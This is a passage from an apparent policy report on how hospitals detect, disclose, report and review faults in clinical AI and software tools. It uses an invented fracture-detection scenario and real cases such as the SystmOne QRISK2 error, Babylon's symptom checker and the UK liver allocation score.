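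The greater difficulty is that clinicians can't disclose an error they haven't noticed. They may also struggle to explain one they have noticed. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 staff in a network of hospitals, clinics and academic departments in Timișoara, Romania. Respondents rated their ability to explain, document and report an AI error to patients and to their institution on a five-point scale. Nurses, who are the most likely to be with the patient, averaged 2.8, the lowest of any group. Legal and compliance staff averaged 3.8.

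People who had seen an AI error or near miss were more confident than those who hadn't (3.4 against 2.9). Experience may have taught them what to do, or better-prepared staff may have been more likely to recognise an error. People who knew more about the rules on liability and reporting were also more confident, even among those in the same kind of job. Teaching nurses those rules would be reasonable to try, but the survey can't show that it would work. The survey covered volunteers in a single network, only 11 of them legal or compliance staff, and measured how confident they felt, not what they told patients.

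Staff would find disclosure easier with a proper record. Popa and colleagues suggest recording the tool's inputs, version and output, what the clinician did, and what happened to the patient. Without those details, a nurse could tell Ruth that "the computer got it wrong" but couldn't answer her questions about what happened.

### Finding patients affected in the past

Sometimes a hospital discovers a fault long after the patients have gone home. It then needs a look-back, a search for past patients who may have been affected, so that staff can reassess and tell them. England's duty of candour starts when a provider becomes aware of a harmful incident, even an old one, but it doesn't clearly require the provider to search for harm it doesn't yet know about. England has had a national framework for recalling patients since 2022, but it is guidance, not law.

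A fault in conventional software shows how a look-back works. GPs used a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, which helped them decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In May 2016 the MHRA announced that it was investigating the version in SystmOne, a record system that about a third of English GP practices used. The fault was in how SystmOne ran the formula, not in the formula itself. It reportedly went back to 2009 and made some patients' scores too low and others' too high.

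The formula did not change, so corrected software could recalculate a patient's risk from her record. The next step in such a search is to find the patients whose care would have been different with the correct score. From July 2014, national guidance recommended offering statins to people with a risk of 10 per cent or more. A patient who scored 8 per cent instead of 13 could have missed that offer, but the error probably made no difference to one who scored 14 instead of 16.

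The date matters too, because the threshold was 20 per cent before July 2014. The patient with a true risk of 13 per cent would have fallen below it in 2012 anyway. GPs also had to think about people whose scores had been too high, since some might be taking a drug they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Each person needed an up-to-date assessment, because a patient's risk in 2010 is a poor guide to what they should take in 2016.

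The MHRA said the risk to patients was low and that GPs would contact individuals if any action was needed. This spares people a worrying letter about an error that made no difference to their care. But patients whom the error did affect might never hear about it if their GP decided there was nothing to do now. A woman who has had a heart attack may want to know that she should have been offered a statin before it, even if she has been taking one ever since.

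It may be impossible to tell her whether the error caused the heart attack. Suppose 100 people with a true ten-year risk of 12 per cent miss out on statins for those ten years, and statins would have prevented a quarter of their heart attacks and strokes. About 12 will have a heart attack or stroke, compared with nine if they had all taken the drug. The fault has harmed about three people, but nobody can identify which three. The honest course is to tell all 12 that they missed a treatment that might have helped. It is less clear whether the statutory duty requires this, because each of them would probably have had the heart attack or stroke anyway.

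Look-backs are likely to be harder for tools that learned from data. There may be no correct formula to run again, so a clinician has to reassess each patient. If the skin-screening tool had cleared 2,000 patients with darker skin and missed 25 melanomas, the clinic would have to examine all 2,000 to find them, which means 80 appointments for each missed cancer. That would still be worth doing, since an untreated melanoma can kill. For a fault with milder consequences, a public notice and an offer of reassessment might be enough.

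When a tool drifts, it may get worse gradually, so the hospital has to decide how far back to search. With an AI scribe, the clinic may have deleted the recording that would show what the note left out. Hospitals therefore need to decide which records to keep before they know of any fault. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but the SystmOne fault lasted about seven years.

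## Where does a report of a faulty tool go?

Before a hospital can look back for affected patients, somebody has to report the fault and somebody else has to act on the report. In the UK, a clinician may report the fault to the hospital's management, which may then pass the report to the developer and the MHRA, the medical devices regulator. The report can be held up at any of these stages.

Maya, an invented radiographer, takes X-rays for the emergency department of an English hospital, which uses software to mark suspected fractures. At night, junior doctors treat patients using the X-ray and the software's output, and a radiologist reads every X-ray within two days. The developer updated the software on a Monday. On Thursday evening, Maya X-rays a cyclist's wrist and sees a thin break, but the software has marked the X-ray as normal. She saw the software miss a similar break on Tuesday.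 The timings below are illustrative, but they suit a fault that could injure someone any day.

### From the X-ray room to the regulator

Maya's first job is to protect the cyclist, which takes a few minutes. She shows the doctor the break before the cyclist goes home, and the doctor splints the wrist and asks a radiologist to confirm the fracture. They can do this without proving that the software is faulty.

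Before her shift ends, Maya records the software's output, the time and the version number, and saves a copy of the marked X-ray. Without the version number, it would be hard to connect the miss with Monday's update. She needs the copy because the software might give a different answer after another update. Ideally the hospital wouldn't depend on her remembering all this. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a system that would log these details automatically, but they haven't yet tested it in a hospital.

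She files a report in the hospital's incident system the same evening without waiting for a third miss, even though two could easily be chance. The British Society of Interventional Radiology's guide, *MHRA adverse incident reporting*, advises staff not to delay a report while they gather more information, and notes that apparently minor incidents can matter more when combined with similar reports. The guide is about reports to the regulator, but the same reasoning applies inside a hospital.

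On Friday morning the report reaches the hospital's clinical safety officer, who oversees the safety of its software. He can act before he knows whether the software is faulty, but he needs to know how badly another miss could hurt a patient and whether a recent change could explain the first two. The update is an obvious possible cause, and a patient sent home with an untreated hip fracture could end up disabled. By noon he has told the emergency doctors to ignore any "no fracture" result and asked the radiologists to read every X-ray the same day. This makes extra work for the radiologists, but it protects patients over the weekend while he investigates.

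He also calls the developer and sends a report to the MHRA that afternoon. Other hospitals probably received the same update, so their patients could come to harm if he waited until he was sure.

By Monday he has a week of data. Before the update, the software missed 8 per cent of the fractures that radiologists confirmed. Since then it has missed ten out of 40. He leaves out the two misses that Maya saw, because she would have reported them even if they had happened by chance. That leaves eight misses in 38 fractures, compared with about three at the old rate. An unchanged tool would miss eight or more only about once in 100 such weeks.

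This still doesn't show that the update was the cause. The department might have started using a new X-ray machine in the same week. A better test is to run the same X-rays through both versions of the software. If the old version catches 92 of 100 fractures and the new one catches 79, the difference can't be due to the patients or the X-ray machine. The hospital may no longer have the old version, so it may need the developer's help.

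Good results at other hospitals wouldn't show that the software works at Maya's. Carroll, Boodhoo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in UK Hospital Medicine*, describe a tool that finds blocked arteries on brain scans. In earlier work, 96 per cent of its positive results were correct, but at one district general hospital only half were.

On Monday afternoon the medical director has to choose between going back to the old version, hiding the new version's "no fracture" results and switching the software off. Going back is probably best, but it takes time from the developer and the hospital's IT staff. Carroll and colleagues report that when 20 NHS trusts introduced a tool for reading heart scans, a shortage of IT staff time limited how many technical updates they could make. Switching the software off is also risky, because a junior doctor working alone at 3 am may miss fractures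 that even the new version would have marked. The director decides to hide the "no fracture" results until the developer can restore the old version on Wednesday. That keeps the useful marks, though a doctor may well treat an unmarked X-ray as a negative result.

The safety officer tells Maya on Tuesday what the comparison showed and what the hospital has done. He promises to pass on the developer's explanation when it arrives. The hospital also starts recalling any patients who went home with a missed fracture.

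Three weeks later the developer sends a corrected version, which finds all ten of the fractures that the faulty one missed. This is weak evidence that the software is safe again, because the developer may have used those X-rays to correct it. The hospital should test the new version on a few hundred X-rays that the developer hasn't seen. It could then run the software silently for a few weeks, comparing its outputs with the radiologists' reports without using them in anyone's care. Carroll and colleagues report that a UK advisory council suggested both kinds of check before a hospital buys a tool, and they are just as sensible before it restarts one. The medical director should set the pass mark before seeing the results, because by then the department will be keen to have its software back.

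### Who can switch it off?

Maya's story went well because the safety officer had the time to investigate and the authority to change what doctors did. NHS standards require both the company that makes health software and the organisation that uses it to have a clinical safety officer. The officer is a registered clinician, trained in risk management, who keeps a log of hazards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But a hospital's senior management authorises the software, so the officer may only be able to recommend suspending it unless management has given them the power to order its suspension. Someone also needs to have that power at night and at weekends.

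Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* mentions advice that GP practices should appoint a safety officer with two days' training before using any medical transcription tool. That may be enough training to keep a hazard log, but probably not to judge whether eight misses in 38 fractures are due to chance.

It is also hard to know how well hospitals follow the standards. In May 2026 HSSIB, England's safety investigator, reported on the software that hospitals use to prescribe and record medicines. It found that national checks don't adequately oversee compliance with digital clinical safety standards, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation*. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) describes large and unjustified differences in how hospitals buy and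 design this software. The report wasn't about AI, but hospitals that struggle to manage the risks of conventional software are unlikely to find the risks of AI easier to manage.

A hospital may also have an AI committee of clinicians, managers and technical staff that decides which tools to use and on what terms. It could sensibly set limits on a tool's error rate or decide whether to restart a tool that has been stopped. But if it meets once a month, it can't respond quickly to a new report. The staff committee in the Right to Override Act would only have to meet quarterly, and it could only advise.

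Agreeing in advance when to suspend a tool could spare a radiographer from having to persuade the manager who bought it that it has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues propose that repeated overrides, falling performance, bias against one group or a safety incident should automatically trigger an alert, a restriction, a suspension or a fresh validation of the tool. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, also call for hospitals to set withdrawal criteria before they start using a tool.

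Maya's hospital could agree to hide the software's "no fracture" results whenever it misses more than 15 per cent of confirmed fractures in a fortnight. With about 80 fractures a fortnight, a sound tool that misses 8 per cent would break this rule by chance roughly once every three and a half years, which seems tolerable. The rule would probably have caught the faulty update, but only after the fortnight ended. Maya reported the problem sooner, so a hospital needs both the rule and reports from staff.

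Of these arrangements, only the safety officer is already a national requirement. The automatic triggers are a design, and the withdrawal criteria are a review's recommendation. There don't seem to be any studies of whether hospitals with a safety officer, an AI committee or preset criteria stop faulty tools sooner than hospitals without them. A hospital could at least test its own arrangements by filing a realistic mock report late on a Saturday and timing how long it takes before someone with the power to act reads it.

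### Who can act outside the hospital?

Hospitals can stop using a tool, but they can't correct it or withdraw it from other hospitals. The outside bodies that might receive a report have very different powers.

| Recipient | What it deals with | What it can do about a faulty tool |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA (UK) | Incidents involving medical devices | Warn the NHS, and stop a company supplying the device |
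| Food and Drug Administration (US) | Incidents involving medical devices | Warn hospitals, and order a recall |
| National authorities under the EU's AI Act | High-risk AI, from 2027 and 2028 | Order the developer to correct or withdraw it |
| General Medical Council and other professional regulators | The conduct of individual professionals | Nothing directly |
| HSSIB (England) | Safety problems it chooses to investigate | Publish findings and recommendations |

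The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which began as a way to report side effects of medicines, also has a form for software. An incident counts if it caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment, and the listed examples include false negatives. The cyclist's X-ray therefore qualifies as a near miss, even though Maya caught the error. According to the MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, healthcare professionals in England and Wales report through Yellow Card, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own reporting systems.

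MHRA guidance says hospitals should report a suspected safety problem as soon as possible, though the law doesn't require them to. Manufacturers must by law report incidents that meet set criteria. The MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* warns them that software mostly harms people indirectly, through the decisions that patients and professionals base on its output. Maya's software, for example, could have led a doctor to send a patient with a broken wrist home without a splint.

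After Maya's hospital sends its report, the MHRA forwards it to the manufacturer, which may contact the person who wrote it. If the incident meets the legal criteria, the manufacturer must investigate and send a formal response to both the MHRA and the person who wrote the report. The MHRA can then publish safety information or issue a National Patient Safety Alert to the health service.

American law puts duties on hospitals as well as on manufacturers and importers. Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report, but only five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The developer of Maya's software would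 probably have to report the misses even if every patient had recovered, because a missed hip fracture can cause serious injury.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will also require a hospital to suspend a high-risk system if the hospital has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. The hospital will have to tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. "Risk" here means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One missed fracture wouldn't meet that test, because every fracture-detection tool misses some, but a miss rate that had more than doubled probably would.

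If the hospital identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, it must tell the developer immediately and then the authority. Developers have their own duty to report serious incidents, but for medical devices the Act limits that duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already covers harm to health. A hospital could therefore have to follow two sets of rules after one incident. Dennstädt and colleagues advise hospitals to decide early which department will handle each duty.

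Professional regulators are the wrong place to report faulty software because they can't order a company to fix it. They can restrict or end a doctor's or nurse's right to practise, which would matter if a doctor kept relying on a tool they knew was dangerous. They can also tell the clinicians they regulate to report elsewhere. The GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* requires doctors to send a Yellow Card for serious suspected reactions to medicines, and refers them to the MHRA's guidance on reporting devices.

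By law, HSSIB can enter premises, require people to provide information, and keep most of what they say confidential, but it doesn't rule on individual complaints. Organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing but don't have to comply. HSSIB also works slowly. According to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, it expects to publish its investigation of AI scribes in summer 2027. That investigation might eventually explain why nobody tested Maya's update properly, but it wouldn't protect patients that weekend.

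### How many faults reach these systems?

The best evidence comes from the public American database of device reports, where a few products dominate. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product account for 594 of the reports: a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98 per cent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but their own breakdown gives 776 reports, or 82 per cent, for the four largest product categories.

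Those products aren't necessarily the least safe. The database doesn't show how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Babic and colleagues also suggest that the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about sending them.

A second study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covers AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration cleared from 1995 to July 2023. Only 5.2 per cent had a reported adverse event, and 5.8 per cent had a recall. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to see. Patients usually notice a broken implant but may never find out that software misread their scan. At least some of the recalled devices had no adverse event on record, so their faults must have been found another way, perhaps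 through the companies' own tests.

The reports that do arrive often omit what an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports in Babic and colleagues' data shows where the event happened. The date is missing from 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. Without locations, an investigator could not tell, for example, whether three reports of missed fractures came from hospitals with the same X-ray machine.

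The categories are also a poor fit. Each report has to describe an injury, a death or a malfunction, and 91 per cent of those on AI devices describe a malfunction. That category suits a glucose meter that gives a wrong reading, but it suits drift or bias much less well, because software that misses more fractures in children than in adults may be working exactly as its developer built it. The two reported deaths were both of people who used the glucose meter, and neither report gave any reason to think that the meter was involved.

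In Britain, some faults seem not to reach the regulator. The MHRA asked GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools, but it told Pulse that a search of its database had found no reports about AI scribes by August 2025. At that time, a growing number of GP practices were using scribes, and the Royal College of GPs already knew that the tools could invent details. It is much more likely that errors went unreported than that none occurred.

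One GP gave a plausible reason in a comment under the article. He wouldn't report a mistake he corrected in his own first draft, so he didn't see why he should report one in a draft by AI. But his slip affects one patient, while the same fault in an AI scribe may recur in thousands of practices. He does have a point about the workload, though. If 10,000 GPs each reported one corrected error a week, the MHRA would receive about half a million reports a year. It would make more sense to collect routine corrections automatically and ask GPs to report only errors that are dangerous or keep coming back.

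Lack of awareness is another reason. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* suggests that some health professionals don't know the Yellow Card scheme covers medical devices, including those that use AI. Professionals also said that staff under-report safety incidents of all kinds, partly because of their workload. Several respondents wanted a national system for AI incidents, with guidance on what to report. Respondents chose to take part, so they may be unusually critical of current arrangements, but HSSIB came to a similar view when it decided to investigate scribes. It saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents aren't mature enough to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks.

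### Faults that fall between the schemes

Some AI tools are not regulated as medical devices. When the MHRA asked GPs to report errors by AI scribes, it also advised them to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Under NHS England's guidance, software that summarises a consultation was likely to count as one. The MHRA's newer guidance, quoted by HTN, takes some of these products out of the device rules, so it is now less clear where a GP should report a scribe that records a symptom the patient never mentioned.

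Small changes in a product's design can also determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an app that suggests what a patient's symptoms might mean. In the UK, the app isn't a medical device if it lists the possible conditions alphabetically. If it adds probabilities, it becomes a low-risk device, and if it claims to make a diagnosis, it moves up a class. They also warn that companies may limit what a product does to avoid regulation. An alphabetical list that left out a patient's heart attack could harm her as much as a regulated version that missed it.

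It can be hard to find out who is using even a regulated tool. The MHRA's public register doesn't show which devices use AI or give details of their intended use. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also found problems in seeing where the health system uses AI. If the MHRA decided that Maya's software was dangerous, it might have to rely on the developer's customer list to find the other hospitals using it.

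Other faults are too small for anyone at one hospital to notice. Suppose the update had raised the share of missed fractures from 8 to 12 per cent at 50 hospitals that each see 40 fractures a week. A typical hospital would go from about three misses a week to about five, which nobody would find remarkable. Together, the hospitals would go from 160 to 240, an increase far too large to be chance. Staff would have no reason to file a report, so a scheme that relies on reports would not detect the 80 additional errors a week. The developer might find them if it received the radiologists' final readings from every hospital. According to HTN, the Commission has recommended processes for manufacturers to report declining performance, but somebody would still have to supply the data.

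Staff may also stop reporting if they never hear back. The manufacturer has to share its response only when an incident meets the legal criteria, and many AI errors that a clinician catches in time may not meet them. In December 2025, the National AI Commission discussed how to give professionals and providers better feedback on the incidents they report. Beyond AI, HSSIB found that replies vary when local NHS bodies pass safety concerns up to regional and national level, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Report finds there is no 'consistent' approach to managing safety risks*.

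Sometimes the person who reported the problem doesn't reply. The maker of the glucose meter recorded several failed attempts to contact one user, and another user refused to help it investigate. A company can't find the cause of a wrong reading if it doesn't know what happened or where. Maya's report would be easier to follow up because she saved the X-ray and the version number.

Fear of an employer is harder to measure. Maya might hesitate if her manager had chosen the software or had promised that it would cut waiting times. British whistleblowing law gives her some protection, and she can send a Yellow Card without asking permission. But the manufacturer may contact her, and in a small department her colleagues could probably guess who had sent the report. The professionals who answered the Commission's call for evidence blamed workload for under-reporting, and it isn't clear how much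 fear contributes. A hospital could find out through an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had ever noticed a fault and not reported it, and why.

The British government plans to address some of these gaps. On 6 October 2026 it said it would take forward all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). They include an improved Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* adds that the Commission wants clearer ways to share safety information and a national system for learning from it. However, the government's response doesn't immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

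## Would an independent review body help?

Maya's hospital took her report about the fracture software seriously. If its managers had instead attributed the misses to chance, and the developer had insisted the update was sound, Maya could still have sent the MHRA a Yellow Card, but the MHRA wouldn't have had to tell her who was right. An independent review body, outside both the developer and the deployer, would examine a challenge like hers and report or rule on it.

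### The case for a referee

One argument for an independent review body is that developers and hospitals can lose money and reputation by admitting faults. A developer may lose customers, and a hospital may have to recall patients and explain why it bought the tool. Both also have reasons to find faults early, since a patient's death would harm them far more than a correction. But their interest in the outcome makes it hard for anyone else to rely on their findings, even when those findings are right. For example, it took an outside test to overturn the claims made for the first Epic sepsis score. However, academics did that test without any official status, so it is better evidence for independent testing than for a new public body.

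The case for an independent review body rests partly on the claim that a single clinician has too little data and too little standing to challenge a faulty AI tool. The claim about data is right, since nobody can measure a tool's sensitivity from 20 cases a year. But a review body would also have too little data unless it could make hospitals and developers hand over their records.

A clinician's standing also affects whether managers listen. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined how babies came to harm at the Countess of Chester Hospital. Clinicians there repeatedly raised concerns, but senior leaders delayed decisive action and often put the hospital's reputation first, according to Mondaq's *Has The NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* If several doctors together can struggle to be heard, one radiographer may have no chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because those concerns were about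 a nurse, and managers may find it easier to doubt software than a colleague.

Some faults recur across sites. The same version of a tool may run at dozens of hospitals, so a score that is wrong for patients on beta blockers at one hospital will probably be wrong for them at the others. Other faults are local, such as when a laboratory sends results in different units from those the software is set up to use. Comparing hospitals can show whether a fault is shared or local, but a regulator with a steady supply of data could do this just as well as an independent review body.

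There is a good case for giving somebody outside the hospital the power to obtain data and the duty to answer when a clinician and her managers disagree. The case doesn't show that a new organisation has to do this.

### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon was a British company whose app asked people about their symptoms, then suggested possible causes and where to seek help. From 2017 David Watkins, a London cancer specialist using the name Dr Murphy, posted recordings of tests in which the app seemed to overlook serious illness. In one pair of tests, the patient was a smoker of about 60 with sudden chest pain and nausea. The app suggested a possible heart attack for a man, but a panic attack or depression for a woman.

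No outside body was responsible for deciding whether he was right. The Care Quality Commission inspects care providers and didn't assess the app's software. Under the MHRA's rules, the app was a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which companies can enter on their own declaration.

Babylon therefore reviewed itself. When Watkins identified himself publicly in February 2020, the company called him a troll. It said he had run about 2,400 tests and considered fewer than 100 of the results concerning, and that its own clinicians had found genuine errors in only 20.

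The figure of 20 in 2,400, or less than 1 per cent, can't be read as an error rate. Watkins was looking for faults and may have run the same case many times, so his tests didn't resemble ordinary use. The company also decided which errors were genuine. Over several weeks, a referee could have collected several hundred written cases that neither side had chosen, asked a panel of doctors to agree on safe advice for each, and run them all through the app.

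In December 2020 the MHRA wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them, TechCrunch reported the following March. He had been raising them for well over three years, and the letter still wasn't a public ruling on whether the app was safe. Babylon had corrected some of the answers he criticised but maintained that its service was safe. The company collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons.

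The gap in the rules remained after the company was gone. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that companies still declare many of their own AI products to be Class I, which limits understanding of the risks to patients. HTN reports that the Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them.

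### The liver allocation score

The UK's liver allocation score, the Transplant Benefit Score, was easier to criticise because its formula is public. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, introduced it in March 2018. When a donor liver becomes available, the score uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor to estimate how long each patient on the list would live with that liver and without it. The patient with the largest difference between the two normally gets the first offer.

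The score counts only the next five years. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for 4.7 of those years with a transplant and 2.9 without one, a gain of 1.8 years. A 65-year-old would live for 4.3 years with it and 2.1 without it, a gain of 2.2, and so would rank first. Over 20 years, the younger patient might gain 12 years and the older one seven or eight, which would reverse the order. The five-year limit means that young adults might rank low even when they are very ill.

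In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues reported that the score implied some patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer, which makes no medical sense. The *Financial Times* reported complaints from younger patients that year, and a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues found that age had a large effect on a patient's priority.

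The main reviewer was NHS Blood and Transplant's own liver advisory group, which had overseen the scheme and includes doctors from the transplant centres. NHS Blood and Transplant defended the score by pointing out that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. This fall in deaths is a good reason to think the scheme saves lives overall, but a complaint that one group gets too few of the livers could still be right. When Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas examined the score in late 2024, more than six years after its launch, it still predicted only five years ahead.

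An outside body with a few statisticians and liver specialists could have worked out in a month or two whether the formula mishandles cancer. Whether a decade of life for a 30-year-old should count for more than five years for a 65-year-old is a question about fairness. Experts can work out how many people each choice would save and of what ages, but they have no special authority to make the choice. If a review body ruled on it alone, it would be taking over a decision that patients, the public and ministers have a stake in.

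### Models from elsewhere

Several existing schemes already give a second opinion on somebody else's decision. They differ a great deal in what they can do about it.

| Scheme | Who may apply | Powers | Speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's independent medical review | Patients whose insurer refuses, delays or reduces treatment | Outside doctors judge the medical case | 30 days once they have the papers, or three if urgent | The insurer must provide the treatment |
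| Air accident investigators | Nobody needs to apply, because operators must report accidents | Take flight recorders, require evidence | A year or more | Recommendations |
| Health ombudsman (England) | Patients and families who have first complained to the provider | Require documents and witnesses | Months | Recommendations, such as an apology, payment or change in practice |
| Speak-up guardians (England) | Staff | None over the decision itself | Days | A route to senior managers |
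| Martha's Rule (England) | Patients, families and staff | A separate clinical team reviews the patient | Hours at most | A change in treatment, if the team thinks it necessary |

California's scheme for reviewing insurers' refusals is the closest to a true referee. A patient can usually apply once she has complained to the insurer. Applying is free, and the decision binds the insurer. In recent years, roughly seven in ten patients with eligible cases got the treatment they wanted, either because the reviewers overturned the refusal or because the insurer reversed it first. This shows that insurers' own checks miss many mistakes, but not that seven in ten of all refusals are wrong, since people with good cases are more likely to apply.

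The reviewers don't need to know how the insurer reached its decision. They assess what the patient needs, so it makes no difference whether a doctor or an algorithm refused her. This approach would also work well for allocation algorithms. An older Australian assigned too low a funding level could have her needs assessed afresh, without anybody having to work out how the algorithm calculated it.

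The weakness of case-by-case review is that it leaves the tool unchanged. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 20 of them win a review, the other 980 refusals still stand. California publishes its review decisions, so researchers have some chance of spotting a pattern, but the reviewers don't have to look for one.

Accident investigators look for patterns. They try to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again, and they leave blame to the courts. Reviewers of AI could use a protected log, like a flight recorder, of what the tool received, what it produced and which version was running. They could also follow accident investigators in not building a case against witnesses, who would then have less to fear. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) already works this way in English healthcare.

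No-blame reviews have critics. The Thirlwall Inquiry raised the concern that some NHS organisations had become so keen to avoid blaming people that they hesitated to hold individuals to account. A developer that hid test results shouldn't escape penalties because the investigator's only aim was to learn. The usual answer is to have the investigator explain the fault and a separate regulator punish any misconduct. In aviation, the regulator, rather than the investigator, also grounds aircraft.

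The ombudsman is useful to injured patients because they can complain without a lawyer. England's health ombudsman can consider clinical judgement as well as administration, unlike the Australian inquiry that did not test the aged care algorithm's results. But complaints concern the provider's service, so the ombudsman might find that a hospital ignored warnings about its sepsis score and still be unable to make any finding against the developer. Staff can't use the ombudsman to pursue a dispute with their employer.

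Hospitals appointed speak-up guardians to support staff after a 2015 review of how the NHS treated whistleblowers, and the guardians handled more than 30,000 cases in 2023–24. A guardian could take Maya's concern to the medical director and check that nobody punished her for it. She would still need someone else to test the software. Most guardians also work for the organisation they may have to challenge, and in 2025 the government decided to close the national office that supports them.

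### Why one body can't work at both speeds

Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after staff failed to act on her parents' concerns. It lets patients, families and staff call for an urgent review by a different team at any hour. They made nearly 5,000 calls in the first ten months of reporting, and NHS England linked 241 of them, about one in 20, to potentially life-saving interventions. Some of those patients might have got the same treatment a little later anyway, so 241 isn't a count of lives saved.

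Ruth would have needed this kind of review if her doctor had accepted the low sepsis score. Her nurse could have called the critical care team, who would have seen that Ruth was confused and breathing fast. Ideally, the team would examine the patient before looking at the score, so that it couldn't influence them too.

A national body would be badly placed to handle urgent disagreements about an AI tool. England has about 120 acute hospital trusts, so if each had one such disagreement a night, the body would take about 120 calls. The person who answered couldn't examine the patient and would often have to send the caller back to the hospital's senior doctor.

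Judging the score itself takes much longer. A reviewer would need roughly 250 patients with sepsis who take beta blockers to estimate the score's sensitivity in that group to within about five percentage points. If Ruth's hospital sees four such patients a week, that would take more than a year. Ten similar hospitals could reach that number in about six weeks, after which someone would have to check the records and run the analysis.

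The two reviews also need different amounts of evidence, since a suspicion that justifies treating Ruth would not justify withdrawing the score from every hospital. It makes more sense for hospitals to settle disputes about patients themselves and send the results to a national body that judges tools. The critical care team could record the tool's output after each call, which would give the national body cases to examine without slowing anyone down.

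### What a review body would need

A body that judged AI tools would first need access to hospitals' logs. Reviewers could use these to see what happened to real patients, but only if hospitals had linked each output to the eventual diagnosis. They would also need to run test cases through the current and previous versions of the tool. The developer wouldn't have to hand over its code for these tests, as long as the reviewers could choose the cases and verify which version they were testing.

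Access is harder when a product depends on another company's model. A company that sells an AI scribe may have built it on a general-purpose language model that it can't inspect. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA will explore "master files" for such models. In drug regulation, a master file lets a supplier give the regulator confidential details that its customers can refer to in their own applications. The proposed files would be optional, so a model company could decline to provide one, and a review body might then have to assess the whole product from its inputs and outputs alone.

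The most contentious choice is whether the body should have the power to suspend a tool. Without that power, a developer might ignore an adverse finding or delay acting on it while patients continue to come to harm. But the body could also use it to switch off a tool that was helping people. If a tool catches ten cancers a month that radiologists would have missed, a mistaken three-month suspension would delay diagnosis for 30 patients. A short restriction would be safer, such as hiding a fracture-detection tool's "no fracture" results for 14 days while reviewers gather data. The MHRA could then decide whether to extend the restriction, and should have to publish its reasons if it refuses. Leaving that decision to the MHRA would also prevent two public bodies from issuing contradictory orders.

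Reporters need protection from the developer as well as from their employer. Watkins concealed his name for about three years, and the company insulted him as soon as he revealed it. The review body should know who a reporter is, so that it can ask for details such as the X-ray or the AI's version number, but it should keep the name from everyone else. Colleagues may still guess who made the report, so any ban on retaliation has to cover people suspected of reporting.

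Taxpayers or a levy on developers could fund the review body. A levy is fair, since developers profit from the tools, but they shouldn't be able to choose their reviewer or pay less after a favourable verdict. California's insurers pay for the state's medical reviews but don't pick the doctors who do them. Charging the person who complains would be a mistake, because someone like Maya gains nothing personally from having the software fixed.

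Much of the body's influence would come from publishing its findings, particularly if it could only make recommendations. It should publish them whether or not it finds a tool sound, so that other hospitals don't repeat the investigation. Recommendations are easy to forget, however. After the Thirlwall report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* announced a single tracker to show whether recommendations from major maternity and neonatal reviews and inquiries have been carried out. A similar tracker for AI recommendations would cost little and would embarrass anyone who hadn't acted on them.

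### Objections

The UK already has many patient safety organisations. Penny Dash's 2025 review for the government found too many and recommended moving several, including HSSIB, into larger bodies. There are similar complaints about AI oversight. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, quotes its finding that stakeholders wanted an approach that addresses "existing duplication and fragmented oversight". Smith and Ives similarly thought that separate professional guidance from each regulator would be unmanageable. A new body would have to agree with the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission, HSSIB and the ombudsman on who handles what, and frightened clinicians would have one more organisation to choose from.

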